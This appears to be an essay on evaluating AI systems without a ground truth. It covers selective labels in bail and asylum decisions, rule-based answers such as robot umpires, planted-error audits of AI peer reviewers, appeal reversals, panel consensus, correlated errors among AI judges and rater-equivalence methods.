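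If those ten would have reoffended at the same 20% rate as the people the judge released, the AI's total would be 10, better than the judge's. But the judge may have jailed them for a reason that isn't in the data, such as a threat made in the courtroom. If seven of the ten would have reoffended, the AI's total would be 15, worse than the judge's.

Kleinberg and colleagues partly got around the problem by using differences in how lenient judges are. Lenient judges release many people whom strict judges would jail, so those people's outcomes are visible. The researchers had the algorithm choose more defendants to jail from among those the lenient judges released, until the total share jailed matched the stricter judges' rate. They could then compare the results, provided that the judges had similar mixes of defendants. This method can't show what would have happened if defendants jailed by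 even the most lenient judges had been released.

In asylum cases, an applicant who receives protection never goes back, so nobody learns whether the danger was real. Only what happens to refused applicants could reveal a mistake, and governments seldom track people after they leave.

Medicine has a milder version of this problem. Resnick and colleagues point out that a biopsy, surgery or long-term follow-up eventually confirms whether a tumor was there. But doctors mostly biopsy patients they already suspect have a tumor. If a doctor and an AI both miss one, perhaps nobody will order the test that would reveal it.

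Even complete outcome data would not fully settle whether a bail decision was right. Releasing someone with a 2% risk of reoffending can be a good decision even if that person then commits a crime, so outcomes are better for judging a large set of decisions than a single one. It also matters which outcome is measured. Hasday cites another study of more than 100,000 pretrial decisions, which found that judges following a simple rule could detain half as many defendants without appreciably increasing the number who failed to appear in court. A judge who was also worried about violence might reasonably reject that rule.

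### Answers fixed by a rule

Sometimes a rule immediately settles which decision is right. In baseball, a pitch that the batter doesn't swing at is a strike if it passes through the strike zone and a ball if it doesn't. Hasday discusses the "robot umpire", which tracks each pitch and compares it with a computer-generated zone. Human umpires get about 8% of these calls wrong, and even the robot's opponents concede that it is more accurate. Major League Baseball has used such a system as the standard for grading its human umpires.

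That worked only after people decided what the machine should measure. The written rule describes a three-dimensional zone, so a pitch that clips the bottom of its front edge or the top of its back edge is a strike. Human umpires usually call such pitches balls, and players and fans expect them to. The league later switched the robot to a two-dimensional zone. When Hasday wrote, it was still debating how to call pitches that touch the corners, which humans often call balls because batters can hardly hit them.

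Hart's point about accepted departures from the rule applies here. If everyone has treated a corner pitch as a ball for generations, an umpire who calls it a ball may be wrong under the written rule or right under the one people actually play by. The 8% error rate depends on which zone the league chooses. The league can't make that choice by measuring pitches more precisely, and this is the main weakness of using a rule as the standard. The doctrinal answers used to score judges and GPT-5 on choice of law had the same weakness where the law was a flexible standard.

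Hasday suggests that where opinion about a pitch is divided, the league could program the robot to call it a strike 60% of the time. This would reproduce the overall pattern of human calls, but it would give identical pitches different calls by design. A game might benefit from that uncertainty, but using the same approach in bail hearings would deliberately add the noise that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein want to remove.

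### Errors planted in the material

Evaluators can also create cases with known answers by inserting errors into documents and checking who finds them. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, did this with 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They made three altered copies of each paper and inserted 357 errors in total. Each copy normally had four errors, one in the mathematics, one in the numbers, one in the citations and one of a more general kind. The errors ranged from subtle, such as a wrong sign on a minor term, to blatant, such as percentages that add up to more than 100.

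Twelve AI systems reviewed the papers, including SKEPTHICAL, which Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves. SKEPTHICAL reads the cited papers and runs code to check calculations. The table shows the share of planted errors that four of the systems found in the astrophysics papers. The three language models worked alone from detailed instructions.

| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors |
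|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SKEPTHICAL | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 71% |
| GPT-5.5 | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21% | 79% | 55% | 58% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 58% | 45% | 36% | 37% |

On the machine learning papers, GPT-5.5 found 81% and SKEPTHICAL 77%, a difference that could be due to chance.

These results are more useful than an agreement rate because they show what kind of error each system misses, and because a system can't improve its score by sharing human reviewers' blind spots. The evaluators also had each system review an unaltered copy of every paper, to catch systems that find errors by flagging everything. For most systems, the false-positive rate was below 10%.

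Training an AI to imitate human reviewers doesn't necessarily teach it to find errors. OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 human reviews from machine learning conferences, found fewer than 3% of the errors in either field, though its size may be the main reason.

Zubeldia and colleagues knew where the planted errors were, but they still needed a way to decide whether a review had identified them. They used a panel of three language models from different companies. The models were unanimous in 93.5% of 4,084 verdicts, but this is weaker evidence that the verdicts were correct than it sounds, because models tend to make the same mistakes. The researchers compared the panel's verdicts with a human's on only one paper. But checking whether a review mentions a known error is much easier than finding the error, so these limitations are probably not a serious problem.

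The main defect is that planted errors may not resemble natural ones, as Zubeldia and colleagues acknowledge. Language models planted the errors, and each had to be small enough to introduce with a minor edit. Authors also make mistakes that no minor edit could create, such as running an experiment that can't answer their question. The test deliberately leaves out whether a paper is new or important, which is often what reviewers disagree about. It also included no human reviewers, so it can't show whether people would have found more of the errors.

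### Reversal on appeal

Courts already identify mistakes by having a higher court review decisions. Hasday proposes using these reviews to compare an AI with trial judges. The AI would decide the same cases and count as more accurate if its decisions matched those of the appeal judges more often than the trial judges' decisions did.

The proposal has some advantages over comparing the AI with the trial judge. Appeal judges usually sit in groups, have more time to consider a point of law, and hear arguments about what the first judge may have got wrong. Many appeal decisions also already exist.

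Appeal judges often uphold decisions they would not have made themselves. On matters of discretion, US appeal courts generally ask whether the trial judge's decision was within a permissible range. A court that affirms a decision can therefore agree with it or only consider it permissible.

This gives trial judges an advantage over the AI. Suppose the appeal judges would have decided 30 of 100 appealed cases differently from the trial judge, but they reverse only 10 because the other 20 were within the trial judge's discretion. The trial judge's decision then matches the final outcome in 90 cases. An AI that always gave the decision the appeal judges would have preferred would match it in only 80, because it would differ from the outcome in the 20 cases where they disagreed with the trial judge but let the decision stand.

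An evaluator could avoid this by using only questions of law that the appeal court decides without deferring to the trial judge. The appealed cases would still be unrepresentative, because losing parties appeal when they can afford it and think they might win. In the United States, prosecutors generally can't appeal an acquittal, so few wrongful acquittals would enter the data.

Hart's point about the scorer also applies to appeal courts. An appeal court's decision has more authority than a trial judge's and may well be right more often, but it is still a human verdict, so an AI could score well by sharing the appeal judges' biases. Hasday's comparison is a good way to find out whether an AI would be reversed less often, which matters to litigants, but being reversed less often isn't quite the same as being right.

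### Comparing the reasons blind

The remaining alternative is to ignore the verdicts and judge which adjudicator explains the case better. Volokh's proposed opinion-writing competition would do this for judges. King and Worthington did something similar for peer review in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (2026).

They used 124 papers and 134 human reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to help academics improve drafts before submitting them to journals. The reviews were unusually good, and 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated the one they received as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each paper twice, once with the human reviewers' instructions and no tools, and once with web access and a prompt written for it.

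Another AI, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did most of the judging. It compared each pair of reviews in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*). Three former journal editors also judged ten randomly chosen pairs without knowing that one review in each pair came from an AI. GPT-5.5 preferred the AI's review every time, and the editors did so in 26 of 30 judgments (Turner, 2026, *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*). King and Worthington found that the AI's review ranked higher in 87% to 100% of pairs, both overall and in separate areas of review such as methods and sources.

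An AI judge may favor AI reviews because of their writing style. But the AI's reviews kept their advantage when King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, and when they compared only reviews of similar length. GPT-5.5 first ranked the reviews without seeing the papers, so it might have ranked some highly for confident but false criticisms. When it later had the full papers, it still ranked the AI's review higher in at least 132 of the 134 pairs. In a separate check, the AI's reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the human ones.

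The editors' verdicts are the best evidence that the result isn't just one AI favoring another's work, but there are only 30 of them. If they were all independent, a rough 95% interval for the AI's success rate would be 70% to 95%. The real uncertainty is greater because the three editors judged the same ten pairs.

*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) collects several objections. A language model produced the dimensions used to compare the reviews, and nobody checked them against dimensions chosen by humans. Almost all the papers were quantitative, and the editors don't seem to have been experts in the papers' subjects. The objection about dimensions doesn't explain why the overall rankings also favored the AI. The one about the editors is more serious, because someone outside a field can tell whether a review is thorough and clear but may not notice that its main criticism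 is wrong.

Other comparisons have been less one-sided. King and Worthington mention two from 2026. In one, human reviewers of 119 articles in *BMJ Open* raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. In the other, two editors at a cardiology journal who didn't know which reviews came from AI preferred the AI's on five of seven criteria. A team at Carnegie Mellon University had expert scientists judge each point in a review separately, which makes it harder for good writing to hide weak criticism. GPT-5.2's full review matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer's on 48.6% of papers. This test was harder than King and Worthington's because the AI had to match the best reviewer of each paper. It also used an older model, GPT-5.2 rather than Opus 4.8.

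A blind comparison shows which reasons readers prefer. Its main limitation is that the better-argued side of a case can still be wrong. King and Worthington's study avoids this problem mainly because it has no verdicts. RapidPeer told its reviewers to help the author and not to focus on whether the paper met a particular journal's standard. Turner therefore thinks the results support using AI to improve papers, but would leave the decision to publish with an accountable editor.

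King and Worthington also didn't measure whether authors improved their papers more after reading the AI's reviews. They could test this by randomly assigning authors one kind of review and having specialists compare the revised papers. A review can also be better than the one it's compared with and still miss a lot. In the planted-error test, Claude Opus 4.7, the version before the one they used, missed almost half of the errors in the astrophysics papers even with detailed instructions.

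## Does the consensus of a panel solve the problem?

When a case has no outcome to check and no precise rule to apply, as many don't, evaluators usually have a panel of qualified people decide it and treat their consensus as the right answer. This removes much of the noise in individual verdicts, but it keeps the errors that the members share. A single consensus label also doesn't show how much the members disagreed.

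### Why a majority can beat its members

The Marquis de Condorcet published the mathematical case for panels in 1785. Suppose a case has two possible verdicts, and each panel member independently has a probability $p$ of being right. A majority of three is right when all three members are right or when exactly two are:

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

If $p$ is 80%, this is 0.512 + 0.384, or 89.6%. The same reasoning gives the other figures in the table.

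| Accuracy of each member | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 98.0% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% |

According to Condorcet's jury theorem, as a panel grows, its accuracy approaches 100% if the members are right more than half the time, and zero if they are right less than half the time. But the theorem assumes that each member's chance of being right is the same on every case, which is rarely true.

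### Errors that a panel keeps

The error equation shows what averaging can and can't do. If $n$ people independently estimate an amount and the panel takes their average, its expected squared error is:

$$\text{bias}^2 + \frac{\text{noise}^2}{n}$$

Suppose the three adjudicators in the compensation example, with a bias of 10 and a squared noise of 66.7, are typical of their profession. The expected squared error is 166.7 for one person, 122.2 for a panel of three, and 105.6 for a panel of twelve. No panel drawn from that profession can get it below 100, the square of the bias.

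A larger panel can be less accurate than a smaller one when verdicts are yes-or-no. Suppose doctors are right 90% of the time on 80 ordinary cases, but only 40% of the time on 20 cases where a misleading symptom leads most of them to the wrong verdict. Each doctor is right 80% of the time overall. The table shows how often their majority label is right and how two AIs would score against it. One AI is always right, and the other always gives the verdict that most doctors favor, so it is right on only 80 of the 100 cases.

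| Panel size | Majority label is right | Score of the AI that is always right | Score of the AI that follows popular opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 84.0% |
| 3 | 84.8% | 84.8% | 90.7% |
| 5 | 85.7% | 85.7% | 93.0% |
| 9 | 85.3% | 85.3% | 94.6% |
| Very large | 80.0% | 80.0% | 100% |

Adding doctors to the panel improves its accuracy at first, because the panel corrects occasional slips on ordinary cases. Beyond that point, adding doctors mainly makes the panel wrong more consistently on misleading cases, and a very large panel is no more accurate than one doctor. The worse AI's lead grows from 4 percentage points to 20, so an evaluator who recruited more doctors would become more confident in the wrong choice.

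### Voting, tie-breaking and discussion

Many panels save work by having two people decide each case independently and bringing in a third only when they disagree. If all three are right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the result is exactly as accurate as a majority vote of three, because a third vote can't change the outcome when the first two agree. The third person reads only 32% of the cases.

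The third person is often more senior. If that person is right on 90% of the split cases, the procedure's accuracy rises to 92.8%. Even a senior member who is never wrong can't raise it above 96%, because the first two members are both wrong on 4% of cases and nobody reviews those. Split cases are also likely to be harder than average, so the senior member may be right less often on them than on cases in general.

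Discussion can be more accurate than any vote, or much less accurate. Suppose three people who are each right 80% of the time talk until they agree. If one member with the right answer can always persuade the others, the panel will be right 99.2% of the time. If the most confident member always prevails, and confidence is unrelated to accuracy, the panel will be right 80% of the time. If one mistaken member can always persuade the others, the panel will be right only 51.2% of the time. Discussion should therefore work best when a member can point to something the others overlooked but will recognize once they see it.

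In a 2018 study of diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, Krause and colleagues had retinal specialists grade photographs of the eye and discuss their differences until they agreed. Compared with these adjudicated labels, the majority vote of a group of ophthalmologists often missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels. The researchers' algorithm performed better when they tuned it on a fairly small set of adjudicated labels and gave it sharper images.

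The study helped establish that the choice of reference standard can matter as much as the algorithm. It is weaker evidence that discussion works better than voting, because the people who discussed the images were also more specialized than those who voted. The specialists' adjudicated label was also the reference standard, so no other label could score better.

### Weighting members by their reliability

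A majority vote counts everyone equally, which wastes information when some members are much better than others. Suppose one member is right 95% of the time and two are right 60% of the time, with independent errors. Their majority is right 81.6% of the time, well below the best member's 95%.

The statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way around this in 1979 that needs no correct answers. It works as follows:

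1. Give each case a provisional answer, such as the share of members who said yes.
2. Treat those answers as correct, and estimate how common each answer is and how often each member gives each verdict when the answer is yes and when it is no.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer on every case.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

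Suppose that half of all cases are positive, and that the panel member who is right 95% of the time says yes while the two who are right 60% of the time say no. The probability of these votes is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152 if the right answer is yes, and 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018 if it is no. The probability that the right answer is yes is therefore 0.152 / (0.152 + 0.018), or about 89%, even though the majority said no.

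The method can find the best member because, if errors are independent, the member who agrees most with the others is probably the most accurate. Here, the member who is 95% accurate agrees with each of the other two on 59% of cases, while those two agree with each other on only 52%.

That inference fails when members share errors. If the two weaker members trained together and always give the same verdict, the method will estimate that they are nearly perfect and that the best member is right only 59% of the time. It can correct for a careless member, but it cannot tell whether two members agree because they are both right or because they make the same mistake.

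### Eleven intensive-care consultants

*The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) shows how much can depend on whose labels an AI learns from. Eleven intensive-care consultants independently rated 60 patient records from a Glasgow hospital, judging how ill each patient was on a five-point scale from six measurements, such as heart rate and doses of adrenaline. The researchers then trained a separate model on each consultant's ratings.

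They then ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from another intensive-care dataset. Half came from patients who left intensive care alive within the next hour, and half from patients who died there in that time. The models often contradicted each other. Cohen's kappa between pairs of models averaged 0.255 and ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. Measured with a version of kappa for more than two raters, agreement was lower for the patients who were discharged (0.174) than for those who died (0.267).

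Combining the 11 sets of ratings by majority vote consistently produced models that were worse than they could have been. In most cases, the researchers got the best results by first checking how well a model could reproduce each consultant's ratings, then combining only the sets that were "learnable". One possible reason is that a majority vote can follow one group of consultants on one patient and another group on the next, so the combined ratings may not reflect any coherent view of illness.

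Sylolypavan and colleagues judged the models by what happened to patients rather than by agreement with the consultants, so this selection rule is less circular than it sounds. But a consultant whose ratings are easy to reproduce may be following a crude rule. The training set was also very small and included few patients in the most severe category, so some of the conflict between the models probably came from having too little data. And the consultants had rated how ill the patients were, not whether they would leave or die within an hour.

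### Treating the panel's answer as uncertain

Another approach keeps the panel but treats its answer as uncertain. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz et al., 2023) applies this approach to dermatology. Several dermatologists listed the conditions that each photograph might show, and their lists often conflicted. Stutz and colleagues used a statistical model to generate many plausible answers for each photograph, rather than merging the lists into one. They then scored AI systems against all of these answers, which gave a range of possible accuracies. They found that the usual method, with one answer per photograph, made the AI look better than the evidence justified.

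Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, object that an image gets the same majority label whether six of ten experts call it positive or all ten do. They adapt common scores, such as AUROC, to use the experts' votes directly. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive image above a randomly chosen negative one.

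Suppose 10 of 10 experts see a finding on one X-ray, 6 of 10 see it on another, and none see it on a third. One AI ranks the X-rays in that order, as the experts would, and another swaps the first two. The first two X-rays are both positive by majority label, so both AIs get a perfect AUROC of 1. The adapted score counts the disputed X-ray as 60% positive and 40% negative, which gives the first AI 0.89 and the second 0.71.

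In tests on skin images and chest X-rays, this change often altered which of four image models came first. On a separate benchmark for finding faulty data, the best method stayed the same, but one that had ranked second at finding wrong labels fell almost to the bottom. Rankings based on the adapted scores were also more stable when Lionetti and colleagues resampled the annotations.

These scores depend on what a split vote means. If the experts err independently, each is right 80% of the time, and the finding was equally likely to be present or absent before the vote, then a 6–4 vote for "present" makes it 94% likely to be present. If the image is ambiguous, 60% may be a fair description. Lionetti and colleagues' formulas accept either number, so the evaluator has to choose. Neither choice helps when all ten experts make the same mistake, because the calculation then treats their wrong answer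 as certain.

### Scoring against one person at a time

Resnick and colleagues go further and argue that evaluators should often score the AI against each person separately and average the scores, instead of combining the verdicts first. They make an exception only when each case has a correct answer and all errors do equal harm.

Suppose that for each case in a test, 60% of people would say yes, and an AI always says yes. It agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. Its agreement with a panel's majority vote is 64.8% for a panel of three, 73.3% for a panel of nine, and nearly 100% for a very large panel. The AI hasn't improved. Its score rises because the majority vote doesn't reflect the 40% of people who still disagree with each answer.

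This distortion can reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose, adapting an example from Resnick and colleagues, that 90% of people would object to each of 35 out of every 100 comments on a website, and 30% would object to each of the other 65. One system flags every comment and another flags none.

| Verdicts used for scoring | System that flags everything | System that flags nothing |
|---|---|---|
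| One person at a time | 51.0% | 49.0% |
| Majority of 3 | 48.1% | 51.9% |
| Majority of 5 | 45.3% | 54.7% |
| Very large panel | 35.0% | 65.0% |

If everyone's judgment counts equally, the system that flags everything is slightly better because it agrees with more of the individual verdicts. Any majority vote of three or more people reverses that result, and a larger panel widens the wrong system's lead. This happens because the majority label omits both the 30% who object to the milder comments and the 10% who tolerate the worst ones, and the first group is much larger.

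The argument is much weaker when there is a correct answer and people's mistakes are mostly random. In Resnick and colleagues' example, an AI with 99% accuracy scores only 74% when compared with one person. Compared with the majority view of five people, it would score 88%, which is still too low but closer to its true accuracy.

Adding people to a panel doesn't guarantee that it will rank AI systems correctly. In one constructed case, two systems have true accuracies of 74% and 64%. The better system leads by 0.08 percentage points when scored against one person at a time, but trails by 0.17 points when scored against a majority of three. An evaluator would need an enormous test to detect either gap, so the example mainly disproves the general rule that more people always improve the ranking. Correlated errors are a more serious practical danger, and scoring against one person at a time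 doesn't remove them. In the example of the misleading symptom, the AI that followed popular opinion outscored the AI that was always right, even when a single doctor was the yardstick.

### How many people is the AI worth?

A score against one person at a time is hard to interpret alone, because even the best possible system can't agree with people who disagree with each other. Resnick and colleagues therefore compare the AI with human panels of different sizes. The AI's rater equivalence is the smallest number of humans whose combined verdicts score at least as well as the AI's. To estimate it, an evaluator needs several independent verdicts on each case:

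1. Set aside one person's verdict on each case to use for scoring.
2. Pick a panel from the remaining people, combine its verdicts, and measure how well they match the verdict set aside.
3. Repeat this with many random choices of people and with panels of one, two, three and so on. A graph of the average score against panel size is the power curve.
4. Score the AI against the same verdicts that were set aside, and find the panel size at which the curve reaches the AI's score.

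Scoring the AI and people against the same person's verdict, set aside beforehand, avoids the unfair comparison between an AI's match with a majority and one human's match with another. Suppose that 80% of people favor one verdict in every case. One person matches the verdict set aside 68.0% of the time, a majority of three 73.8%, a majority of five 76.5%, and a majority of nine 78.8%. An AI that scores 76.5% therefore does as well as a majority vote of five people.

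The curve flattens as it approaches 80%, so a small difference in the AI's score can mean a large difference in the size of the panel it matches. An AI that always gives the popular verdict, right or wrong, scores 80%. No finite panel reaches that score, so the AI's rater equivalence is infinite. Rater equivalence measures how well an AI predicts another person's verdict, which is the right measure when people's views define the answer.

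Resnick and colleagues calculated how many people each of three existing systems was worth, using a score that penalizes confident predictions that turn out wrong. One system predicts whether people will consider a Wikipedia comment a personal attack. After they adjusted its probabilities to match the observed frequencies, it was worth 7.63 people, which means using a panel of eight on 63% of comments and seven on the rest. Without that adjustment, it was worth 4.24. The system's developers had reported that it beat groups of three but lost to groups of five. Their result differs partly because they scored the system against a majority of ten and used a different sample.

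A system for judging the credibility of news events did much worse. Its rater equivalence was 0.48, so it was less informative than asking one person about half the events and guessing from the overall average on the others. For pairs of images on Reddit, knowing which had more net upvotes was as informative as asking 2.39 people which was better, even though most of the images had received hundreds or thousands of votes.

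The Reddit result also shows how the comparison can make a machine look better than it is. Resnick and colleagues normally combine verdicts by looking at what happened on similar cases. If two yes votes and a no were followed by another yes 90% of the time, the panel's prediction is a 90% chance of yes. When they used the raw share of votes instead, Reddit's rating rose from 2.39 people to 11.41. Under that method, a single vote becomes a prediction of 0% or 100%, which scores very badly when the next person disagrees. Reddit's rating rose because the panels' votes were combined less effectively, even though the upvotes were no more informative than before.

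### Panels of AIs

AI models are cheap enough that an evaluator can have many of them judge every case, but this is a weaker remedy than it would be if their errors were independent. Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question from one leaderboard wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them on different architectures.

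*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much such correlation weakens a panel. Nine models from seven families each judged 1,000 items from four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI they picked the better of two hypotheses, and in RewardBench the better of two AI responses. For the first three datasets, the correct answer was taken to be the most common one from 100 people.

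Kohli converted the average correlation between two models' errors, $\bar{\phi}$, into an effective number of independent votes. For $k$ models:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

On MNLI the average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the number above about 2.6.

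| Dataset | Best single model | Majority of nine | Expected majority if independent | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

The panel's majority answer was no better than the best single model on MNLI and clearly worse on the other three, although an evaluator would need the correct answers to know which model was best. Even when all nine models gave the same answer on MNLI, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The rate would have been about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

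The obvious remedies did not work. Using only one model from each family lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Dawid and Skene's method got 70.7% on MNLI, slightly worse than a simple majority vote, as we should expect, because it counts shared errors as evidence of reliability.

Some of these "errors" may be reasonable answers. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so nine models could count as wrong for siding with 45 people against 55. But the effective number of votes was only 2.67 even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and it was lowest on RewardBench, which has fixed answers. The comparison with people is less convincing, because Kohli judged them against their own majority, so a mistake that most of them made could not count against them. By that standard, Kohli estimates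 that ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes.

Even the effective number of votes can overstate how much a panel improves accuracy. In the example of the misleading symptom, any two doctors' errors have a correlation of 0.25, so the formula gives a very large panel four effective votes. But that panel is right 80% of the time, the same as one doctor.

The most recent evidence comes from peer review. Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences, and compared the models with the original human reviewers. Each model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores as well as other humans' scores did, so each would pass the usual comparison with a human baseline. Together, all eight models scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. The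 models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans' errors.

The human baseline couldn't show this, because each model is compared with it separately. A model that is as good as one reviewer can replace one, but eight such models can't necessarily replace eight reviewers, or even four.

Discussion didn't help the models either. Wei and colleagues ran them through a review process with authors' replies, a discussion among reviewers and a final decision. The models came to agree more, but their shared errors persisted. The researchers tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out weaknesses the models had missed and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

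All these figures use human reviewers as the standard. Even the combined AI reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that humans had raised, but some of the human criticisms may have been mistaken. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) also notes that the measure gives no credit for problems that only the AIs found. This helps explain how King and Worthington could find AI reviews better than expert ones. They compared the quality of individual reviews, and eight excellent reviews can still all miss the same weaknesses.

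Newsroom America also reports a test in which nine AI models each acted as the final decision-maker. All nine contradicted the conference's real decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, but on 5.8% when they read the human ones. The conference had based its decisions on those same human reviews, so reading them gave the models a better chance of matching the outcome. The difference therefore doesn't show that the AI reviews led to worse decisions.

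If correlated errors are the main problem, a person may add more to an AI panel than another model would. In Shi and colleagues' study, Sonnet's errors correlated at 0.60 with Gemini's and at 0.41 with those of groups of three people. By Kohli's formula, Sonnet and Gemini together count as 1.25 independent votes, while Sonnet and a group of three people count as 1.42. The advantage is modest, and it depends on the people deciding before they see the model's answer.

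## When is agreement still worth measuring, and how should it be reported?

Agreement with human decisions can still be worth measuring despite its limits, most obviously when the AI's job is to predict or reproduce those decisions. For example, an AI might apply a website's usual moderation standard to comments its moderators have no time to read.

An AI's disagreement with humans is also informative when the humans agree with each other. Suppose that each of five people is right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and both verdicts are equally common. The odds that a unanimous panel is right are 0.8⁵ to 0.2⁵, or 1,024 to 1, while the odds for a 3–2 majority are only 4 to 1. An AI that contradicts the unanimous panel is therefore almost certainly wrong, unless all five people share a mistake. That mistake would also be worth finding, because it probably affects many other cases.

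Matching current practice can matter in itself where people hold the authority to decide. The University of Cambridge's *AI in university assessment* recommends that humans keep authority over final marks, and that anyone who wants to use AI first test it against local marking practices. If an AI marked more strictly than the examiners, it would change the university's standard without anyone deciding to. An agreement score can reveal such a change, but it can't show whether the change would be an improvement.

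Finally, agreement is cheap to measure, and it can be measured when outcomes are unavailable. The human verdicts often exist already. For the AI verdicts, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, paid about $12 per 1,000 from OpenAI's GPT-6 and about four cents per 1,000 from JEV, a model that returns only a verdict and its probabilities.

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) recommends measuring agreement as a last resort, when no reference standard exists and experts can't construct one.

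### State the purpose and choose the cases

The first step in a sound evaluation is to decide what the score is for. The FDA advises developers to choose between measuring accuracy and measuring agreement before they collect any data. If a good reference standard exists but is too expensive to use on everyone, developers can use it on a sample. Making the choice early takes a few meetings, and it can save a lot of money if someone realizes that outcomes are available.

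The evaluator also has to choose the cases, and leaving out the difficult ones makes any system look better than it will be in use. Dubois and colleagues recommend reading some cases by hand and deliberately including more of the rare but important kinds, such as mental health crises that make up only 5% of a chatbot's conversations.

The evaluator then has to correct for the extra cases. If an AI agrees with humans on 60% of crisis conversations and 90% of the others, its overall rate is 88.5% in ordinary use, where 5% of conversations are crises, but 75% in a sample where half are.

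### Have several people decide every case

Next, several qualified people decide every case without seeing the AI's verdict or each other's. This is a noise audit with the AI as an extra participant. Collecting the human verdicts is usually the most expensive step. If five people spend 10 minutes on each of 400 cases, they need about 333 hours to produce 2,000 verdicts. GPT-6 could decide the same 400 cases for about $5.

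Some tasks are much quicker. No More Marking, a company that sells essay marking to schools, has teachers read two pieces of writing and pick the better one. It reports that each decision takes 27 to 34 seconds. At that speed, 2,000 verdicts would take 15 to 19 hours.

An evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose between testing more cases and having more people rate each case. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology, used simulations to find the best balance. The researchers fitted a statistical model to five sets of human ratings, such as judgments of whether a comment is toxic, then simulated a crowd of human raters and two AI systems. The first system's answers followed the same distribution as the humans', while the second's were partly noise (30% in the main results). Knowing that the first system should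 win, the researchers calculated how many human ratings a test needed to detect the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

The budgets tested ranged from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 raters per case. The table shows the smallest budget that worked and the number of raters per case that gave the clearest result at that budget. The first measure is how often a system's most common answer matches the humans'. The second, total variation, compares the full spread of answers, so it distinguishes a 60–40 split from a 90–10 split.

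| Human ratings | Matching the most common answer | Matching the spread of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per case | 1,000 ratings, 120 per case |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 ratings, 1 per case | 500 ratings, 80 per case |
| Offensive text, raters from 21 countries | 2,500 ratings, 2 per case | 1,000 ratings, 140 per case |
| Job-related tweets, 5 categories | 250 ratings, 1 per case | 250 ratings, 40 per case |
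| Job-related tweets, 12 categories | 500 ratings, 100 per case | 250 ratings, 240 per case |

The best balance between the number of cases and the number of raters per case depends mostly on what the evaluator wants to measure. For matching the most common answer, it is usually better to cover as many cases as possible, with one or two people judging each. Measuring the spread of opinion takes dozens of people per case. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that the usual one to five raters per case are often too few and that evaluators often need more than 10. They also find that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if evaluators divide them well between cases and raters.

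These numbers don't translate directly into a test plan. A thousand ratings at 140 per case cover only seven cases, and 250 at 240 per case cover just one. So few cases can be enough in the simulation because it adds noise to the worse system's answers on every case. A real AI might do well on those seven cases and badly on other kinds of case. The simulation also defines the better system as the one that reproduces human opinion, including any bias the humans share. Pandita and colleagues did not test their results on newly collected ratings, which they say was beyond their lab's budget.

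The first study also treated every rating as independent, although in most datasets each person rates many cases. A lenient rater affects every case they judge, so 100 verdicts from one person are less informative than 100 verdicts from 100 people.

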